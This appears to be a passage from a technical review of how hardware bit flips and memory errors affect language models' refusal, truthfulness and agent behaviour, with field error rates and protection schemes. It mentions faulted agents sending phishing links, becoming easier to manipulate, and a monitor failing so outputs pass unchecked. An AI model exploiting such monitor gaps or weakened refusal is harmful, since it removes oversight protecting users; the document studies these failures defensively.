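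This kind of recovery is also less likely to help with safety. The agent has a reason to try again when a malformed call fails, but not when a correctly formatted call succeeds in sending a phishing link.

Some faults led to actions that were valid but wrong. The researchers give one example from each benchmark: a misread number, an unjustified change to a transaction, and a report sent to the wrong person. They do not count how often this happened. A check that looks only for broken formatting or unreadable text would miss all three.

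### The extra text produced

Faults increased the average number of tokens Qwen3.6-27B produced per run by 38 percent across the three tests. The increase was 51.3 percent on HomeBench (from 1,656 to 2,505), 31.7 percent on Agentic Misalignment and 5.6 percent on AgentDojo.

Most of the extra text came from runs that failed, although Rubey and colleagues attribute it to recovery. In their data, runs with token storms account for 96 percent of the extra tokens, and the agents never recovered in those runs. All the other runs together added only about 1.5 percent to the total output.

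The AgentDojo figures fit this explanation. Token storms ended some runs early, which reduced the number of turns by 5.1 percent and the amount of text the model read by 3.5 percent.

Unusually long output is therefore good evidence that a model has broken down completely. It may not help detect a fault like the replayed one, which left the agent able to do its work.

### Truthfulness after a single bit flip

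No other published study appears to have measured refusal, toxicity or harmful actions in a language model with random bit flips in its stored weights. Wen and colleagues, for example, tested a wide range of error rates but scored only mathematics and programming tasks. The closest results concern truthfulness.

Huang and colleagues included TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit false or misleading answers, among their 13 tests. They flipped one random bit in a weight and repeated this ten times for each question. Average accuracy across their three models fell from 62.8 to 62.2 percent when the fault was present while the model read the question, and fell less when the fault came later.

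Truthfulness declined less than most other abilities. Under the same conditions, accuracy fell by 1.1 to 1.9 points on five of the six other English multiple-choice tests and by 4.2 points on a programming test. Two of the models started with only about half of the TruthfulQA questions correct, so their scores had less room to fall. But Gemma, which started at 83.9 percent, also lost only 0.6 points on TruthfulQA, compared with 1.5 on a science test where it had started slightly lower.

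Sun and colleagues found the same pattern with a subset of 100 questions. TruthfulQA was the most robust of their nine datasets, with an average change of 0.04 percent. Its scores improved when the faults were in calculations instead of stored weights.

These results are mildly reassuring, but they are weak evidence about refusal. They come from multiple-choice questions, which faults affect less than written answers. The test also measures whether a model identifies or favours the true answer, and a model could still do that while becoming more likely to help with dangerous requests.

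### Refusal when every weight is slightly wrong

In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested refusal with random noise instead of bit flips. They added noise to every weight of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and gave the model harmful requests from the HarmBench collection. They scored the answers with HarmBench's own classifier, with the guard model Llama Guard 3, and by checking whether the answer began with a refusal phrase. They also measured average accuracy on 11 tests of general ability.

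The table gives percentages, and the last row shows the effect of rounding the weights to four bits instead of adding noise.

| Change to the weights | General accuracy | Harmful, HarmBench classifier | Harmful, Llama Guard 3 | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 10.7 | 8.3 | 13.3 |
| Weak noise | 64.9 | 14.7 | 11.0 | 16.3 |
| Medium noise | 62.3 | 15.7 | 15.3 | 21.7 |
| Strong noise | 59.9 | 16.7 | 22.3 | 28.3 |
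| Rounding to 4 bits | 65.3 | 21.0 | 18.3 | 22.8 |

Harmful answers rose with each increase in noise by all three measures. The percentages suggest a sample of about 300 requests, so the four-point rise measured by HarmBench's classifier under weak noise could be chance, but the 14-point rise measured by Llama Guard 3 under strong noise is too large to be chance.

Refusal looks much more fragile than general ability when one counts failures, but about equally fragile when one counts successes. Under strong noise, wrong answers on the ability tests increased by about a quarter, while harmful answers increased by more than half on one classifier and nearly tripled on the other. Under the same noise, the model lost 12 percent of its correct answers and 7 or 15 percent of its safe ones, depending on the classifier.

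The two classifiers' results also diverge more as the damage grows. When Liu and colleagues added noise to the model's activations instead of its weights, the strongest level raised the harmful share to 23.3 percent on HarmBench's classifier and 62.7 percent on Llama Guard 3. At that level, general accuracy had fallen to 51.8 percent. One possible reason for the gap is that HarmBench's classifier flags answers that carry out the request, which a badly damaged model often cannot do, while a guard model may flag unsafe content even in a poor answer. A fault study could therefore reach a very different conclusion depending on which classifier it used.

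Rounding to four bits lowered the model's general accuracy by 2.5 points, about as much as weak noise did (2.9 points). But it raised the rate of harmful answers by about 10 points on both classifiers, while weak noise raised it by 4.0 and 2.7 points. Two changes with similar effects on accuracy can therefore have quite different effects on refusal.

Additional safety training made the model safer both with and without noise. After 100 training steps, the share of harmful answers under strong noise fell from 16.7 to 12.0 percent as measured by HarmBench's classifier, and from 22.3 to 10.7 percent as measured by Llama Guard 3. The increase caused by the noise shrank only slightly on HarmBench's classifier, from 6.0 to 5.3 points, but fell from 14.0 to 5.0 points on Llama Guard 3.

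Liu and colleagues then tried a short extra training stage that repeatedly shifts the weights at random and adjusts them according to how the model's safety changes. This resembles training a binarized network with flipped bits. Under strong weight noise, the share of harmful answers fell by only another 1.3 percentage points according to HarmBench's classifier and 1.0 according to Llama Guard 3, while the share of answers without a refusal phrase rose by 0.9 points. With about 300 requests, each change amounts to four answers or fewer.

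## Error rates and error protection in deployed hardware

Researchers deliberately injected the faults into these agents and language models. In a data centre, error-correcting codes repair most memory errors before a program reads the data, and the system normally stops the program when it detects an error it cannot repair. A running model is therefore at risk mainly from errors that are neither repaired nor detected. Field records give a rough idea of how common these errors are.

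### Memory errors in data-centre GPUs

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors*, collected error logs from three supercomputers that use Nvidia's A100 GPUs. On one of them, Delta, about half of the GPUs are a related model, the A40. The A100's error-correcting code repairs single-bit errors but only detects double-bit ones. The table counts one event each time the log showed new double-bit errors, regardless of how many.

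| | Delta | Polaris | Perlmutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 849 | 2,240 | 7,604 |
| GPU-hours | 7.3 million | 14.7 million | 45.8 million |
| Single-bit errors, repaired | 173,936 | not recorded | 7,010,888 |
| GPUs with single-bit errors | 43 | not recorded | 344 |
| Double-bit errors, not repaired | 9 | 39,837 | 17,926 |
| Double-bit events | 2 | 44 | 77 |
| GPUs with double-bit errors | 2 | 68 | 35 |

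That is 123 double-bit events in 68 million GPU-hours, or about one every 550,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a single GPU would average about 63 years between events, and a cluster of 1,000 GPUs would average one every 23 days.

The millions of single-bit errors came from a few GPUs. On Delta and Perlmutter, more than 95 percent of GPUs logged none in roughly a year of records. Errors also came in bursts. Delta logged 112,656 single-bit errors, about two-thirds of its total, on one day in August 2023. At the height of that burst, the count rose by about 300 a minute for eight hours, so the errors probably came from repeated reads of a few defective memory cells.

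These error rates are far below the rates in studies of binarized networks. A GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory holds 320 billion bits, so one wrong bit is an error rate of about 3 in a trillion. At 0.1 percent, which several binarized image classifiers tolerated easily, 320 million of its bits would be wrong.

An older study, *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale* (2024), covers the Summit supercomputer and its 27,648 V100 GPUs. Double-bit errors were rare there too, but they always ended the running job, and GPUs that had already had one were more likely to have another. On the newer machines, Zhu and colleagues found that the set of GPUs with errors changed more over time. Single-bit errors gave some warning of double-bit errors on Perlmutter, where 29 of the 35 GPUs with double-bit errors also had single-bit errors, often on the same day.

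In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) found that the rate of uncorrectable errors per GPU was 3.2 times as high on a newer group of H100s as on Delta's A100s. They counted 24 errors in 2.1 million GPU-hours on the H100s and 34 in 9.6 million on the A100s. Most of the gap comes from memory size, because each H100 has 96 gigabytes and each A100 has 40. Per gigabyte, the average time between errors was only 24 percent shorter on the H100s.

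Meta's experience with H100s was somewhat better. Ko and colleagues cite Meta's 54-day Llama 3 training run on 16,384 H100s, in which uncorrectable memory errors caused 72 interruptions. That is one interruption every 18 hours for the cluster, or one every 295,000 hours per GPU.

### After an uncorrectable error

Cui and colleagues report that on an A100 or H100, the system then ends the programs using the faulty address, so that the error cannot spread, and marks the faulty row of memory for replacement by a spare. The replacement takes effect only after the GPU restarts. In one case, the machine was out of service for 19 hours. The H100s could not replace the faulty row in 8 of the 24 cases, while the A100s had no such failures.

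Stopping on an error is a fairly safe way for a language model to fail, because it gives no answers until it restarts with fresh weights. But if an error stops a monitor running on its own GPU while the model keeps running, the model's output is released unchecked unless the operator has set the system to hold back anything the monitor has not processed.

### Errors that correction misses

Some errors get past the code because they affect more than two bits. Ko and colleagues explain that GPU memory typically stores 16 check bits with every 256 bits of data. When the memory reads a block, the check bits produce one of 65,536 patterns. One pattern means no error, 272 each point to a single flipped bit, and most of the rest signal an error that the code cannot repair. An error in three or more bits can produce one of the 272 patterns by chance. The memory then changes the wrong bit and continues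 as if it had repaired the error. This type of code catches about 99.6 percent of errors larger than two bits. An alternative code that can repair eight neighbouring bits at once catches only about 86.8 percent of the errors it cannot repair.

Other errors arise while the GPU is calculating, so they never pass through the memory's error-correcting code. When hardware gives a wrong result without reporting an error, engineers call it silent data corruption. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, looked for it in language-model training at ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Their software checked a share of the calculations as they ran and repeated or cross-checked the suspicious ones. In 35 million GPU-hours it found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, or about one incident every 1.9 million GPU-hours. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure in training.

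The true rate may be higher, since the software did not check every calculation. The rate also depends on how quickly a company removes faulty hardware. ByteDance found 13 of the incidents in the first half of the period and 5 in the second, after it had removed faulty GPUs.

Every incident came from a lasting defect that caused errors again on the same GPU, within seconds in some cases and after days in others. Lei and colleagues examined eight of the faulty machines. Seven made calculation errors, and one had a memory fault that flipped a single bit without triggering the error-correcting code. The flipped bit was in an intermediate result, but the same memory also holds the weights.

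Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 defective GPUs, also at ByteDance. They conclude that the errors came from the computing circuits, not from error-corrected memory. The memory fault that Lei and colleagues found is a single exception. Neither the number of errors the memory had corrected nor the temperature indicated which GPUs were defective.

Testing hardware before use catches only some of these defects. A quarter of the faults appeared in tests before deployment, while 40 percent appeared about a year after deployment. Standard stress tests missed more than 60 percent of the defective GPUs. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the calculation that had exposed each defective GPU, some GPUs made a mistake every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million attempts.

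These findings limit how far the fault tests on language models apply to data centres. Rubey and colleagues kept one stored weight wrong for an agent's whole run, which error correction makes unlikely. Sun and colleagues disturbed one calculation once, whereas a defective GPU can produce the same error many times, often only for certain operations and input values. Neither test reproduces the fault that ByteDance found most often. The ByteDance studies looked for wrong results during training but did not measure how the finished models behaved.

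Errors during training can also alter the weights the model is learning, and the developer then copies those weights to every machine. Comparing a running model with its saved copy would not reveal the damage, because both contain it.

### Hardware with weaker protection

Many cheaper devices lack error correction, partly because conventional error correction raises costs by requiring 12.5 percent more raw memory capacity. In *UniCASE*, their work on image classifiers, Hassan and Rehman (2026) assume unprotected memory and say that this reflects many ordinary GPUs.

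Memory without error protection may still have few errors. Ko and colleagues cite an average of 0.07 errors per device per month in DDR4, a common type of server memory, across 100,000 ByteDance servers. At that rate, an unprotected device would average one error every 14 months, and restarting it would reload the weights. A million such devices would have 70,000 errors a month, probably concentrated on a small number of defective ones. An owner would probably not notice a flipped weight that left most answers unchanged.

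The high-bandwidth memory in data-centre accelerators is much more prone to errors. In a two-year Huawei study that Ko and colleagues also cite, an older generation averaged 35 errors per device per month. The next generation, which the H100 uses, added error correction inside the memory chips.

Memory produces far more errors at low voltage than at normal voltage. Hassan and Rehman cite a natural rate of about 1,095 errors per million cells per billion hours for one type of on-chip memory. At that rate, a chip with 448 kilobytes, like the one Di Mauro and colleagues built, would have one flip about every 28 years. At the lowest voltage where that chip's memory still worked, 1 percent of its bits, or about 37,000, were wrong at once. The high error rates in the binarized-network studies are therefore relevant to devices whose designers accept errors to save energy, and to memory with imperfect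 cells, but they are far above what ordinary memory produces at its normal voltage.

Computers in orbit are exposed to more radiation because the atmosphere doesn't shield them. The number of bit flips depends on the orbit, the shielding and the type of memory, so error rates recorded on the ground are a poor guide. If the natural rate rose a thousandfold, for example, the small chip described above would have one flip every ten days. These would still be single faults, far fewer than a steady error rate of 1 percent would produce. But a particle can also flip several neighbouring bits at once, which simple error correction handles badly, and radiation can permanently damage a chip.

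### Keeping values in a plausible range

Most protection schemes for neural networks rely on some bit errors being much more harmful than others. In tests by Ko and colleagues, errors in the top exponent bit could ruin a language model at a rate ten million times lower than the rate at which sign and fraction errors began to matter.

Their scheme, RangeGuard, therefore protects the approximate size of each number instead of its exact bits. It works as follows:

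1. When the memory stores a number, it notes which of a few size ranges the number belongs to.
2. It calculates check bits from these range labels and stores them in the space that GPUs already set aside for error correction. It does not store the labels themselves.
3. When it reads the number back, it works out the label again and compares it with the check bits.
4. If the label has changed, it works out the correct one and replaces the number with a typical value for that range.

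One version of RangeGuard uses four ranges: below 2, from 2 to 4, from 4 to 8, and 8 or more. Suppose the top exponent bit of a weight flips and turns 0.02 into about 7 × 10³⁶. RangeGuard detects that the number belongs in the lowest range and replaces it with 0.5, which is 25 times too large but no longer overwhelms the rest of the network. If a lower exponent bit flips and turns 0.02 into 0.32, the number stays in the same range and RangeGuard does not change it.

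This version can handle damage to two separate 32-bit stretches in a 256-bit block, far more than an ordinary code can repair. But after a single flip, an ordinary code restores the weight exactly, while RangeGuard either substitutes an approximate value or lets a smaller error through undetected.

Ko and colleagues tested RangeGuard with a mixture of single flips and larger clusters in both weights and activations. Without protection, the accuracy of their two language models fell sharply at an error rate of around one in 10 billion. With RangeGuard, accuracy stayed close to normal up to one in 10 million for Llama-3.1-8B and one in a million for Llama-3.2-1B. In a simulated GPU, the scheme slowed programs by an average of 0.008 percent.

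The RangeGuard paper measured accuracy on ImageNet photographs and on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test, but did not test refusal or monitoring. RangeGuard should help preserve any behaviour against the enormous values that make a whole model useless. Whether refusal also withstands the smaller errors that RangeGuard allows is unknown, and multiple-choice accuracy is weak evidence either way.

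### Correction bits inside the weights

*SANAI* stores the check bits inside the model's own 8-bit weights, so it needs no extra memory. It first selects the layers that most need protection. In the language-model tests, it takes the four highest bits of 12 weights at a time and calculates 88 check bits for these 48 bits. It then writes the check bits into the lowest bits of weights in other layers, where small changes do little harm. When the hardware loads the weights, it can use the check bits to repair up to 12 wrong bits in each group.

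Ten image networks and ten language models stayed within about one percentage point of their normal accuracy with up to 12 percent of bits wrong. This result depends on where the errors are. They were placed only in the protected layers, and the layers holding the check bits were assumed to have none.

If only the 48 protected bits have errors, at a rate of 12 percent, a group has about six errors on average, and only about one group in 300 has more than the 12 that the code can repair. If the check bits have the same error rate, the average rises to about 16 errors per group, and the code fails in most groups. The result therefore does not show that a language model still works when 12 percent of all its bits are wrong.

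The choice of which layers to protect also matters for safety. For image networks, the method injects errors into one layer at a time and protects the layers where accuracy falls most. For language models under random errors, it ranks layers by the size of their weights. Neither ranking accounts for refusal. The method typically protects 20 to 40 percent of a model. Zong and colleagues found that the weights behind refusal were spread over most of the layers, so some of those weights would probably be unprotected.

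The language benchmarks in the experimental set-up are perplexity, three tests of knowledge and reasoning, and TruthfulQA. None of them measures refusal.

One-bit weights cannot use this method, because they have no low-order bits to spare.

### Stronger protection for critical bits

Hassan and Rehman protect some bits of each weight more strongly than others. Their format fits 11 data bits and five check bits into a 16-bit weight. One data bit replaces the highest exponent bits and records only whether the weight is smaller or larger than 2. No combination of bits can then represent a number above about 131,000, such as 10³⁸.

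Five check bits can distinguish 32 situations, but correcting every single error and every run of two or three adjacent errors in a 16-bit word would require distinguishing 46. The researchers therefore chose which bits to protect by flipping each data bit in turn and measuring the effect on image classification. Errors in the four most critical bits lowered accuracy by up to 80 percent, so the code protects these bits and the check bits against single, double and triple errors. It protects four less critical bits against single errors only and leaves the three lowest bits unprotected.

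Without faults, the format reduces accuracy only slightly. Among three networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the largest loss was 0.4 percentage points, from 79.6 to 79.2 percent. The fault tests used the same networks and handwritten digits, at error rates between one in 100 million and one in a million. Hassan and Rehman also intend the format for language models, but these tests cover only image classification and do not measure refusal or monitoring.

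Still, a ranking of bits is more likely to apply to other behaviours than a ranking of weights like the one Gao and colleagues used, because a bit's position determines how much a flip changes a weight, whatever the weight's role in the network.

The format also sets every weight smaller than 0.0001 to zero. This did not harm the image classifiers, but it changes the model before any fault occurs, so a developer would have to check its effect on refusal separately.

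### Detecting and repairing damaged weights

Another approach is to let errors happen and find them quickly. The simplest version reloads the whole model from a clean copy, but this is slow for large models, and some small devices must fetch the copy over an unreliable network. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) presents a quicker method. After the model writes an answer, but before the user sees it, the system runs a fixed test input through the model. It then compares the resulting numbers with a stored record from the intact model, and any difference means that something has changed.

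The system then clears the processor's temporary memory in case the error is there. If the difference remains, it compares the output of each layer with its own record and narrows the search to particular rows and columns of weights. It uses extra stored data to calculate the exact original values of up to 50 damaged weights per layer. This data takes up 1.9 to 5 percent of the model's memory, and the repair is more than 100 times as fast as reloading the model. If the fault keeps coming back, as it would in a defective memory cell, the system alerts an administrator.

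Tahmasivand and colleagues injected 500,000 single-bit flips into each of ten language models. With a test input of 200 tokens, the detection method caught 91.1 to 99.8 percent of the flips, depending on the model, and added 1 to 7.7 percent to the running time. With a one-token input, it caught only 8 to 48 percent.

The flips it missed were mostly in the lowest bits of the weights. The researchers call these flips safe because they did not noticeably change the model's perplexity. This is plausible for such small changes, but the researchers report no refusal rate for models with undetected flips.

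For safety, the exact comparison has an advantage over a test of accuracy, because it does not depend on what effect a damaged weight has. It could in principle catch a fault like the one Rubey and colleagues replayed, which made an agent easier to manipulate without reducing how many tasks it completed. But Karamat notes that a single fixed input may leave some parts of a model inactive, and a fault there would go unnoticed. A brief error in a calculation could also be gone by the time the test runs. The intact model must also produce exactly the same numbers every time, which ordinary software does not guarantee. Zheng and colleagues achieved this reproducibility in training with almost no loss of speed.

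Karamat's own method, BitFlipScope, works with or without a clean copy of the model. When there is a clean copy, it compares the internal signals of the two models block by block to find where they diverge, then checks only the weights in that area and restores any that are wrong.

Without a clean copy, the system scales each block's contribution to the model's signals to eight levels, from 60 to 140 percent of normal. At each level it records the change in the model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. A block whose changes are much larger than those of the other blocks is probably damaged, so the system reduces its influence.

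This second method can miss a fault that weakens refusal but hardly affects ordinary text, because the loss would look normal. Its repair turns down a whole block, which also weakens the intact weights in it, including any that support refusal. A model could therefore regain its fluency and still refuse less than before.
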